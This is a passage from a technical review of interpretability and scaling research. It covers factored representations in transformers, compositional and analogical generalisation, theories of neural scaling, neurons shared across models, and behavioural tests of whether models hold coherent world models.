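If the switches are independent, the factored representation loses no information. A model that gives the first switch a 90% chance of being on and the second a 20% chance can multiply them to get 18% for both. But suppose the model learns only that the two switches are in the same position, so there is a 50% chance that both are on and a 50% chance that both are off. Each switch then has a 50% chance of being on, and multiplying these probabilities gives 25% for both, which is too low. If the model then learns that the second switch is on, the joint representation puts the first at 100%, while the factored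 one leaves it at 50%.

To see which representation training produces, Shai and colleagues generated data from five hidden processes. At every step, three processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. Together, the five symbols determined one of 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens. (Describing each of the last two processes still takes two dimensions, although they don't have three ordinary hidden states.) A four-layer transformer then learned to predict the next token. It was given no indication that each token stood for five separate symbols.

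Accounting for 95% of the variation in the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. By this measure, a factored representation should need 10 dimensions and a joint one 135. The main model had only 120 activations at each position, so it had no room for the full joint representation. Models with 480 did have room, so their similar results are better evidence.

The researchers also varied one process at a time while holding the symbols of the others fixed. The dimensions that each process used added up to 14, compared with 12 for all the processes together, so their directions overlapped very little. Even the vectors the model first uses to encode each token had split into parts. They varied in about 12 dimensions, as expected if each three-symbol process uses two and each four-symbol process uses three.

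A factored representation is possible even when the factors influence one another. In a second experiment, each process depended on the symbols of earlier ones, and the transformer again represented the processes separately. This works because the model can determine those symbols from the token and then update its belief about each process separately.

In a third experiment, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. A genuine token carries information about all five processes, while a random one carries none. Because the model can't reliably distinguish them, its beliefs about the processes become correlated, and a factored representation makes its predictions worse. At every noise level, the transformers first compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With little noise, they continued to use about ten dimensions. With more noise,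 they slowly used more dimensions and their predictions improved.

In February 2026 Shai and colleagues described this as a bias towards factoring, even when it reduces accuracy. The abstract of the version of *Transformers learn factored representations* for the machine-learning conference ICML reports only that the models gradually expand to recover accuracy. The more cautious wording seems right, because the early phase would also occur if gradient descent learned the strongest regularities first and the weaker correlations later.

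Shai and colleagues present their work as a reason for representational optimism. It shows that ordinary training can find separate factors and keep them separate without any reward for doing so, which the skull experiment might lead one to doubt. However, the data did consist of five separate parts, all active at every step. No factor appeared in two unrelated contexts, which is where Kumar and colleagues expect a second copy to form. The researchers also measured only how the model's activations were arranged, not whether it could predict combinations of symbols missing from its training data.

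### Knowing the factors but not how they interact

A model can have separate representations of all the right factors and still fail on a new combination, because the factors may interact. Schwarcz (2026), in *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space*, gives the example of judging the time of day from the light, which is much easier for someone who also takes the season into account. To measure the cost of ignoring such interactions, he compares two ideal observers. One tracks all the variables jointly, and the other updates its belief about each variable separately:

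factorization regret = KL(joint observer's belief ‖ separate observer's belief)

KL measures how far the second belief about the task-relevant variable is from the first. In the two-switch example, the joint observer becomes certain that the first switch is on, while the separate observer still gives that a probability of one half. The regret is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit.

Schwarcz trained recurrent networks to infer one hidden variable from a series of observations that depended on several. Networks whose weights were all trainable matched an observer that inferred the variables jointly. Networks with random internal weights, in which only the output could learn, improved only to the level of an observer that treated the variables separately. These networks also sometimes misread the evidence, becoming confidently wrong and moving further from the truth as more of it arrived. When the variables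 did not interact, the two kinds of network performed equally well.

He then asked whether a network could learn the interactions themselves and apply them to new sets of variables. It could, but only when it had trained in a world with enough different variables, which again suggests that variety matters.

Later layers may also fail to use factors that earlier layers represent separately. In some of Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, the task description listed the modules, so the network received them already separated. In the networks that failed to generalise, this information faded in the deeper layers.

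### Composition improves with size, analogy may not

A network with structured understanding should be able to reuse the organisation of one domain in another, which requires more than joining two known facts. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities in the same small transformers. They invented two groups of ten items and labelled the relation between every pair within a group. Both groups had the same pattern of relations, so each item had a counterpart in the other group, just as the sun in the solar system corresponds to the nucleus in an atom.

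In the composition task, a transformer had to follow two relations in a row, for example, working out that Alice is Carol's grandmother because Alice is Bob's mother and Bob is Carol's father. In the analogy task, it had to name an item's counterpart in the other group. The training data included answers to some questions of both kinds, and the researchers held out 10% of each kind for testing.

The transformers learned the training facts first, then composition, and analogy last. Composition improved steadily as the transformers became wider or deeper, but analogy did not. Transformers with 64 activations per position almost never learned analogy, those with 128 or 256 often did, and with 512 it became harder again. Deeper transformers could also do worse at it.

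The deeper transformers originally failed because the researchers used the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, for every depth. When they tried other learning rates, the deeper transformers did well. The decline at the largest width could have a similar cause, so we shouldn't conclude that scale harms analogy. Analogy does seem more fragile than composition. Strong weight decay prevented analogy but not composition, and some transformers learned analogy and later lost it.

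When analogy worked, the representations had a simple additive form. The vectors for the two groups had lined up, and adding one fixed vector f to an item's vector gave roughly that of its counterpart:

u(counterpart) ≈ u(item) + f

This is what reuse of a single structure should look like, but the researchers did not change f to test whether the answers would change too. They found a related pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. As a prompt with a similar puzzle passed through the later layers, the vectors for corresponding items moved closer together and the right answer became more probable. Something else could have caused both changes.

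### From small networks to large models

The small experiments show that standard networks can learn to compose and that the range of combinations in their training data matters greatly, but we can't infer from them whether a particular large model has learned to do so. Redhardt and colleagues knew every module and held-out task because they had invented them. Nobody has a list of the parts that make up language, or knows which combinations a model has effectively seen. Large datasets are also less varied than their size suggests. Uselis and colleagues found that most noun-adjective pairs never occur in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, and that even plausible ones such as "tiny seat" are rare or missing.

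They also tested two kinds of large vision model, OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINO. They used two combinations per value to estimate a vector for each colour, shape or other property value, then classified the remaining combinations using sums of these vectors. The best model exceeded 90% for at least one property in every dataset, but none came close to that for every property. The high scores are hard to interpret because combinations that were new to the classifier may have been in the model's original training data.

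Image generators give similarly indirect evidence. Redhardt and colleagues prompted four of them for scenes such as a panda that has melons for eyes and wears a Hawaiian shirt. The generators did better on the types of scene whose parts a linear probe could decode from their activations. Differences in decodability accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success. But some scenes may be harder than others, which would lower both decodability and success.

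Ma and Anand (2026) ran the most direct test on language models in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models to write short programs that transform coloured grids, using a language of 119 basic operations that the models could not use beforehand. Each problem showed three grids before and after the change. The models had to write a program without first working through the problem in text, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of 64 attempts was right.

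Ma and Anand tested what kind of example teaches a model to combine two operations. Many examples that seem to need two operations can be solved with one. Flipping a grid top to bottom and then left to right is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. And if all three grids in a problem are symmetrical, a flip has no visible effect, so a program without the flip also fits. The researchers gave the 8-billion-parameter model 450 examples of single operations and 100 of pairs. It solved 18.3% of new two-step problems when they removed both kinds of shortcut, 6.9% when the grids allowed shortcuts, and less than 1% when the programs themselves could be shortened.

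Larger models did better, but the number of good examples mattered more.

| Two-step examples in training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.0% | 18.3% | 25.4% |
| 250 | 29.6% | 33.6% | 36.6% |

Making the model eight times larger raised the score by 7 or 8 percentage points, while increasing the number of examples from 100 to 250 raised it by 11 to 15. The smallest model with 250 examples beat the largest with 100. The scores for the smallest and largest models each come from a single training run, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

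Success was also uneven. The 8-billion-parameter model solved at least some problems for 139 of 427 pairs of operations. It did well when the second operation enlarged the grid and never succeeded when the second operation cropped it. After training on 250 two-step examples, it solved only 2.2% of three-step problems. Some decline is expected, since a model that often fails with two steps will fail more often with three. But reinforcement learning that rewarded correct programs of up to five steps produced no detectable improvement on problems with three or four. To perform reliably at a given number of steps, the model seemed to need training examples with that many steps.

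## How internal structure changes with model size

Size may matter more during a model's original training, when it is trained on every subject at once, than it did when Ma and Anand trained models to write grid programs. Researchers have measured how size affects loss in many models, but only a few have measured how it affects internal organisation.

### What the scaling law leaves open

When researchers train models of different sizes on ample data, the loss usually follows

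L(N) = L∞ + A·N^(−α)

The formula L(N) = L∞ + A/N^α relates a model's loss to N, its number of parameters. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and A/N^α is the avoidable loss. Researchers fit the constants A and α to the results. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models α is about 0.35, so a model with ten times as many parameters has 10^(−0.35) ≈ 45% as much avoidable loss.

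An engineer could reduce the average error of a half-empty addition table by filling in more cells, starting with the most common sums, or by replacing part of the table with the rule for adding column by column. If the frequency of the sums follows a power law, filling in cells is enough to produce a scaling law. A model's loss could therefore fall because its internal structure improved or only because it covers more cases.

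### Learning more skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, or quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. A larger model has room for more of them and learns the most useful ones first. Suppose the kth skill matters for a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and learning it lowers the loss on those predictions by a fixed amount. After n skills, the avoidable loss comes from all the others:

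L − L∞ ∝ Σ k^(−(α+1)) over k > n, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α)

If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the scaling law follows. For example, with α = 1, going from 10 skills to 20 cuts the sum from 0.095 to 0.049.

To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues invented 500 small tasks, some much more common in the data than others. In each task, a network had to determine whether three particular bits of a 100-bit string contained an odd number of ones. As the networks got wider, the average loss fell smoothly, but each task went from unsolved to solved around a particular width. This shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law when the data consists of separate tasks.

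The results for language models are less clear. In Pythia models, the loss followed a power law across six sizes, but the largest model, with 6.4 billion parameters, did not fit it. The loss on some words dropped suddenly at one size, but on most words it fell gradually over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting those words draws on several skills. That may be right, but we would also see gradual improvement if there were no discrete skills.

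They also automatically grouped predictions by which weight changes would improve them, and tentatively found that the groups' frequencies matched the scaling law. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that such groups often don't correspond to skills a person would recognise, and that the theory treats skills as independent when many build on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training steps.

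The theory also implies a limit on what increasing model size can do without new data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that if a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill, training on the same text again doesn't supply new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text there is.

A quantum can be a fact or a procedure, so the derivation applies equally to a network that learns general rules and to one that fills in a table. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, groups the derivation with theories that treat networks as tables. Adding money and adding distances could be one quantum or two. If a larger model merged the two into one, the formula could not represent the change, because its number of skills only grows with size.

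### Giving features more room

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) suggest that larger models may instead represent much the same features with less interference. They trained small networks to compress many features into m dimensions and then reconstruct them, and adjusted weight decay to control the amount of superposition.

With little superposition, a network gives the commonest features a direction each and ignores the rest. Its loss depends on how often the ignored features occur, much as in the theory of quanta. With strong superposition, it represents every feature, and the loss comes from their overlaps. Among ν directions of length one in m dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least

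√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

For three directions in two dimensions, the minimum is √(1/4) = 0.5, which is the overlap between directions 120 degrees apart. When features far outnumber the m dimensions, the minimum approaches 1/√m. The loss depends on the squares of the overlaps, so doubling the width roughly halves the loss. This holds for a wide range of feature frequencies, but not when a few features are far more common than the rest.

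Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. A model's output matrix has one direction for every token in its vocabulary. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, and the part of the loss that depends on size fell as m^(−0.91), close to the predicted m^(−1). The loss is better evidence than the overlaps, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. But even the loss result is hard to attribute to width alone, since the wider models were also deeper.

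If this explanation is right, scale reduces one kind of entanglement. But it doesn't necessarily reduce fracture, because extra room separates five redundant copies of a concept just as well as five different concepts. The measurements also cover only tokens at the model's output, not the concepts in its middle layers.

### Remembering rare tasks

A third explanation concerns competition during training. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that small models fail to learn some tasks even with unlimited data, including tasks they could learn if trained on nothing else. In their simplest setting, a network with room for N features learns a mixture of tasks, and they prove that the best choice is to keep the N features with the highest utility:

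utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature within the task

Suppose one task makes up 97% of the examples and a second task makes up the other 3%, and the features of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first five features have utilities from 0.97 down to 0.039, all above the 0.03 of the rare task's main feature. The common task's sixth feature has a utility of 0.027. A network with room for five features therefore learns only features of the common task, and a network with room for six also starts to learn the rare task.

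Size also affects how long a network remembers a rare task. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task from training for long stretches, such as 1,280 steps, and presented its examples in one large batch after each stretch, keeping the total number of examples the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch and forgot it before the next. Wide networks remembered what they had learned about the rare task and built on it, because they had already learned the common tasks well enough that those tasks no longer caused large weight changes.

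The researchers checked this account by training OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks. The tasks used 100 arbitrary tokens. One was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions, and they also solved problems held out from training. So they had learned something general, as in grokking, rather than just memorising more examples.

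Larger models also contained more of the features needed for the tasks, such as a direction for the hidden order and the sines and cosines used in modular addition. Weight changes caused by ordinary text often conflicted with those the comparison task required in the 20-million-parameter model, but were almost perpendicular to them on average in the billion-parameter model.

Because Huang and colleagues controlled the data, these experiments are good evidence that a model's size can determine whether it learns a rule. Song and Ye had found that larger networks memorise sooner. Huang and colleagues suggest that memorising can help a model learn general rules, since a model that retains examples for longer has more chance to find what they have in common.

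However, learning an additional rule is different from using one rule in several contexts. The tasks in the simple setting had no features in common. If two tasks needed the same feature, its utilities for both would add up, so sharing it would greatly benefit a network with limited capacity. A larger network would benefit less. The theory explains why larger models cover more rare tasks, but it gives no reason to expect them to share more features between tasks.

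### Watching a representation sharpen

Farrugia-Roberts directly measured a representation in transformers of a fixed size, about 142,000 parameters, while varying the length of training. The transformers had to predict symbols from a process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor would track the probability of each state. These three probabilities add up to 1, so they correspond to a point in a triangle, and the possible points form a fractal. A linear probe can read an approximate version of this fractal from the transformer's last layer.

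Averaged over 16 transformers, the probe's error and the avoidable part of the prediction loss both fell roughly as power laws over 10 million training steps. The pattern gradually became sharper. When Farrugia-Roberts continued training one transformer to 100 million steps, the probe's error began to rise at about 50 million steps and then started to level off. He suggests that, because a network of finite size can't compute the ideal probabilities exactly, the transformer was converging on a slightly different representation and had passed close to the ideal on the way.

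The experiment shows that a network's internal structure can improve as steadily as its predictions, which we would not expect if the network were only a lookup table. But it shows only a correlation between the two. Every prediction in this task also depends on the same three states, so the transformer had no separate contexts in which to build a second copy of that structure.

### Neurons that several models share

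The most direct measurements across model sizes come from Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They looked for "Rosetta neurons", which are neurons that behave alike in separately trained models. For each pair of language models, they ran about 10 million tokens of text through both and computed the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. Two neurons count as a match if each is the other's most strongly correlated counterpart.

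The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The number of shared neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared neurons, so the proportion that are shared falls by about 60%. Vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Untrained networks had few shared neurons and did not show this trend.

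The shared neurons also became more selective as models grew. In language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how much each neuron's effect on the output is concentrated on a few tokens. This concentration rose with model size for shared neurons and stayed near zero for the others. For vision models, they used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the images that most strongly activate a neuron have one visual feature in common. The proportion of neurons that passed this test rose with model size among shared neurons and fell among the others. Both measures only roughly indicate whether a neuron has a single meaning.

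In larger Pythia models, the shared neurons responded more often to specialised text such as code and mathematics, although all the models trained on the same mixture of text. One neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model distinguished JavaScript from code in other languages with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. A JavaScript neuron without a match in another model scored 0.09.

Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that a network can give only a limited number of features their own neurons. In their account, a larger network can do this for more of the important features, but the number of minor features that have to share neurons grows even faster.

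Superposition alone doesn't make the unmatched neurons disorganised. Redundancy can also leave neurons unmatched. Even if both models contain several near-copies of a neuron, some copies may have no match, because each can match at most one neuron in the other model. A growing number of duplicates, or of features in superposition, could help explain why the shared fraction shrinks. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to test reuse at several model sizes, as Feucht and colleagues did at one size for calendar arithmetic.

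### Do models converge on one representation?

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if one model trains on pictures and another on text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real objects, because pictures and captions are like different shadows of the same things.

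To compare two models, they gave both the same n items, or matching pictures and captions, and found each item's k nearest neighbours in each model's activations. The alignment is the average fraction of neighbours that the two models have in common:

alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ |neighbours of i in model A ∩ neighbours of i in model B| / k

Huh and colleagues measured how much two models agree by comparing the items each model represents as most similar to a given item. If the models' lists of the 10 nearest items have three in common, the item scores 0.3, and the scores are averaged over all items. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between that score and 1 was mostly noise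 or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models' representations to converge as the models grow. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find a good one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. The first reason resembles representational optimism.

Later work has weakened the evidence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that greater width or depth can by itself inflate similarity scores. After a correction for this effect, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared, although models still agreed about which items are close neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke et al., 2026) found that even this agreement drops substantially when the comparison uses millions of items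 instead of about a thousand. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a dog may be the only other dog, so two models can agree without representing dogs in the same detail.

Even a perfect alignment score would reveal little about fracture. If a network stored a second copy of every activation alongside the first, all distances would grow by a factor of √2, and every item would keep the same neighbours. The score therefore can't show whether a network stores a concept once or twice. Rotating the activations doesn't change the neighbours either, so the score also doesn't measure whether features line up with separate units.

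Models may also agree because they share training data. Two models trained on similar text could both acquire the circle of months that Karkada and colleagues traced to word statistics, without sharing a mechanism for using it. Huh and colleagues also argue mathematically that certain learners will converge on a measure of how often things occur together. Shared data could also explain the shared neurons, since OPT's training data included parts of the text collection used for Pythia. Dravid and colleagues' vision results are somewhat stronger evidence, because they found matches between models with quite different training objectives. A quirk of one training method is therefore unlikely to explain the matches, but independently trained networks could still learn the same set of partial rules.

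### Size and better algorithms

Today's best models differ from older ones in much more than size. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. He adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. So we can't assume that a newer, more capable model is larger, or that scale produced whatever interpretability researchers find inside it.

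The scaling law also usually describes only the loss after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the later reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for things like solving problems and writing working code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models with almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. So capability can rise a lot while the loss hardly changes. These figures don't show whether reinforcement learning reorganised the models or taught them to make better use of what they already contained.

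Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, still regards the loss as the key to tracking progress. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from his figures that OpenAI's loss on a fixed set of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. These figures come from successive models, which may differ in size, data and algorithms, so they don't give a scaling law of the form L(N).

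Some algorithms help more at larger scales, so the contributions of size and algorithms don't simply add up. The research organisation Forethought cites an example in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. At about 10¹⁵ training operations, switching from an LSTM, an older recurrent network, to a transformer was equivalent to using about six times as much compute. At 10¹⁷ operations, it was equivalent to using 28 times as much. Algorithms can also change a network's organisation without changing its size, as in Sheppard and colleagues' experiments.

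## Testing for a coherent model of the world from behaviour alone

The companies that train the most capable models rarely let outsiders examine the models' internals, so researchers would like a test that needs only outputs. Block's conversation machine shows that outputs alone can't establish how a system works, but some comparisons between outputs reveal much more than others. Marking answers one at a time is a weak test, and it is better to check whether answers that depend on the same fact agree with each other.

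### Two routes to the same junction

In a simple example, a street runs west to east through four junctions, A, B, C and D. A car starts at A and moves one junction east or west at each step, but it can't go west from A or east from D. A network is trained only on lists of legal moves, such as "east, east, west", and learns to predict which moves can come next.

After "east" the car is at B, and after "east, east, west" it is at B again. Anything legal after the first list is therefore legal after the second. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, uses this to define a state without mentioning places at all. For two histories s₁ and s₂,

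s₁ and s₂ lead to the same state ⟺ for every continuation x, s₁x is legal exactly when s₂x is legal

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two measures based on this idea, for any domain with finitely many states. *Compression* compares histories that lead to the same state. If a network allows "east, east" after "east" but not after "east, east, west", it has treated B as two places. A pair of histories scores 1 if the network allows the same continuations after both, and 0 otherwise.

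*Distinction* compares histories that lead to different states. B and C are hard to tell apart because a car can go either way from both, and the difference appears only after two moves. A network that treated them as the same state would still produce only legal next moves there.

| Next two moves | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|
| East, east | Legal | Illegal |
| East, west | Legal | Legal |
| West, east | Legal | Legal |
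| West, west | Illegal | Legal |

"East, east" is the only two-move continuation that is legal from B and illegal from C. Suppose a network accepts everything legal from B, but from C it rejects both "east, east" and "west, east". It has found the true difference and added a false one. Its recall, the share of true differences it finds, is 1, and its precision, the share of its differences that are true, is 1/2.

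A network has to do well on both measures. One that always allowed both moves would treat all four junctions as one place, so its compression would be perfect but its distinction recall would be 0. Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example, a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

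### Taxi rides in Manhattan

They then tried the measures on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 stretches of street. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each training example gave the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions. One transformer trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million routes that were shortest after a random change to the street lengths, and a third on 91 million random routes. To test the transformers with detours, they sometimes replaced a transformer's chosen turn with a random legal one.

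| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 10% of turns | Detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Near-shortest | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The first network found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places, but a few detours ruined almost all its routes. Even the third network treated the same state differently about half the time, depending on how the car had reached it.

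Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the third network's routes between 6,400 pairs of places. Their program used real streets wherever it could, and added a new one only when a route made no sense without it. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. When they inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate, the map came out much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that random errors in following an accurate map could not fully explain the network's mistakes.

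The variety of training routes probably mattered more than the size of the network or the number of examples. The network trained on near-shortest routes had 17 times as many parameters and 14 times as much training data as the one trained on shortest routes, but it did no better. The network trained on random routes did far better than the near-shortest one, although it was the same size and had less than three times as much data.

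Random routes show where streets lead even when no sensible driver would take them. A network trained on shortest routes can't tell a street that doesn't exist from one that is merely a bad choice. This partly explains the low distinction scores, because the test treats a turn as rejected if the network gives it a probability below 1%. It doesn't explain the poor compression, since the best way on from a junction is the same however the car arrived. Othello networks trained on random games and on championship games showed the same contrast.

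### A good map and a lost position

*World Modeling in Transformers* reports a much better map inside the random-route network than its behaviour suggests. The researchers found a direction in the activations for nearly every junction, and could identify 99.6% of the junctions with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network used these directions, they subtracted the one for the car's real junction and added the one for another junction, where a different turn led to the destination. In 200 such cases, the network chose the right turn for the new junction 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the edit used random junctions and 0% without an edit.

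The network also represented the streets, though less clearly. When the researchers activated the direction for a junction and gave the network a legal move, the direction that grew most was the one for the correct next junction for 77% of streets.

The network makes errors when it misidentifies the current junction. It stores junctions in superposition, so the directions that represent them interfere, and when the signal for the current junction is weak, a wrong one can become more active. This happens most in long rides that are still far from their destination. Positions at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from its end made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides, but 5.4% in the rides used to reconstruct the map. The control with random errors couldn't rule out this explanation, because a network that mistakes one junction for another follows the wrong junction's streets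 instead of making random errors.

The compression test is sensitive to the same problem. In all 146 pairs of histories examined, the network's activations identified the correct shared junction after both histories, yet 94 pairs failed the test. The failures arose later, along the continuations. When the researchers moved the destination further away without changing the histories, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the activations still almost always identified the right junction.

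A low score therefore doesn't prove that a network has split one place into two. But the behavioural tests were right about the other two networks. The researchers could reliably identify only 13% of junctions in the shortest-route network and 17% in the near-shortest one. When they strengthened the correct position in the random-route network throughout each ride, its compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, so losing track of position may not be its only problem. Different tests gave different answers for the random-route network, and *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that this can happen and that researchers have no agreed standard for deciding whether a model has a world model.

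Some of the failure also came from stopping training too early. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the random routes six times instead of once, because performance had not levelled off after the first pass. A standard transformer then scored 0.65 for compression, and 85% of its routes stayed valid when random detours replaced three-quarters of its turns. They trained another network to predict its own next activations as well as the next turn, which encourages it to keep a summary of the ride that it can update after every move. This network scored 0.71 for compression, and 95% of its routes stayed valid under the same detours.

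But the measures don't always improve together. A network trained with a third method scored only 0.32 on compression but handled detours slightly better than the standard one. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a network to predict several turns at once improves compression, whereas Teoh and colleagues found almost no change.

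### Searching for one illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, point out that the 1% threshold in the taxi study is arbitrary. They avoid needing a threshold by looking only at the move a network ranks highest. An opponent plays legal chess moves chosen to lead the network into an illegal reply, and one illegal reply proves that the network has not fully learned the rules.

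The 24 trained networks had 86 million parameters each, and all of them made illegal moves. The table shows how often two of the opponents succeeded against networks trained in the standard way on random games.

| Training games | Opponent plays random moves | Opponent seeks an illegal reply |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| 2 million | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 67.3% | 97.2% |

Training on twenty times as many games made the network noticeably more reliable against a random opponent, but an opponent looking for weaknesses could still find one in nearly every game. We would expect this if more data mainly improved coverage. Balogh and Jelasity also found no sign in most of the networks that the board a probe could read affected the next move, unlike in Othello-GPT.

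This standard is very strict. Few people could play a whole game of chess from a written list of moves without attempting an illegal one, and few taxi drivers could name every legal turn at 4,580 junctions. A network that fails such a test has imperfect rules, but it may still have a good general rule that it sometimes applies to the wrong position.

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, gave people and models the same test in 43 small grid worlds with hidden rules. Each player first explored a world without any goal, then had to fill in a hidden part of a scene, notice when the rules had changed, or plan how to reach a target. The 517 people did substantially better than five leading models of the time, a gap that Warrier and colleagues attribute to how the models explored and revised their beliefs. People therefore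 do better than models on some coherence tests, but this one measures how well a player learns an unfamiliar world, and the models may have had good representations of familiar ones.

### Larger models

Another objection is that the taxi and chess networks are small and were trained only on turns or moves. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating plans that fit everything stated so far. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leads to the same state as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so a model should accept the same further statements after either.

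GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the whole seating plan, but scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised Llama 3's compression from 0.18 to 0.25 and its recall from 0.23 to 0.57. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, with 110 billion parameters, had the best compression score, 0.53. Size seems to have helped, but models that were nearly perfect at solving the puzzles were still inconsistent when given only partial information. The samples were small, and the models are now several generations old.

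Later models have done better at predicting what happens next in worlds described in text. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in one simulated science laboratory rose from 57% to 73% after three examples. Smaller open models reached 98% there after fine-tuning on records of what each action had led to. In a simulated online shop, where the possible results are much more varied, models prompted with examples reached only the mid-50s in percentage accuracy. These scores cover only single-step predictions, so they don't show whether a model gives consistent answers after different histories.

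There is also a theoretical reason to expect capable systems to contain world models. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, which an examiner can extract from the agent's choices. But the theorem is about what information the agent has, so a machine with separate street maps for taxis and buses could satisfy it as easily as a machine with one map for both.

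### How many examples a new task needs

Teaching a network something new can reveal this kind of duplication. Suppose a network trained on the four-junction street now has to learn which junctions have a café. There are 231 legal routes of one to ten moves from A, and each ends at one of the four junctions. A network that represents the junctions could learn the answer for every route from four examples, one for each junction, whereas a network that treats every route separately would need all 231.

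The amount of training a network needs to learn a related task is one of the more direct measures of structure available from behaviour alone, because an example can improve answers elsewhere only if the network uses something in common for both. Broad training data alone is also less likely to be enough to pass this test, because the examiner can invent a task that the data didn't contain.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test called the inductive bias probe. A few examples never determine what a learner should predict elsewhere, so its predictions depend on its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of pattern it tends to learn. The examiner first proposes a world model, which says which inputs share a state, and then:

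1. gives every state a random label, 0 or 1;
2. fine-tunes a copy of the network on about 100 labelled inputs;
3. records the copy's predictions for other inputs;
4. repeats this with new labels, 100 times in all.

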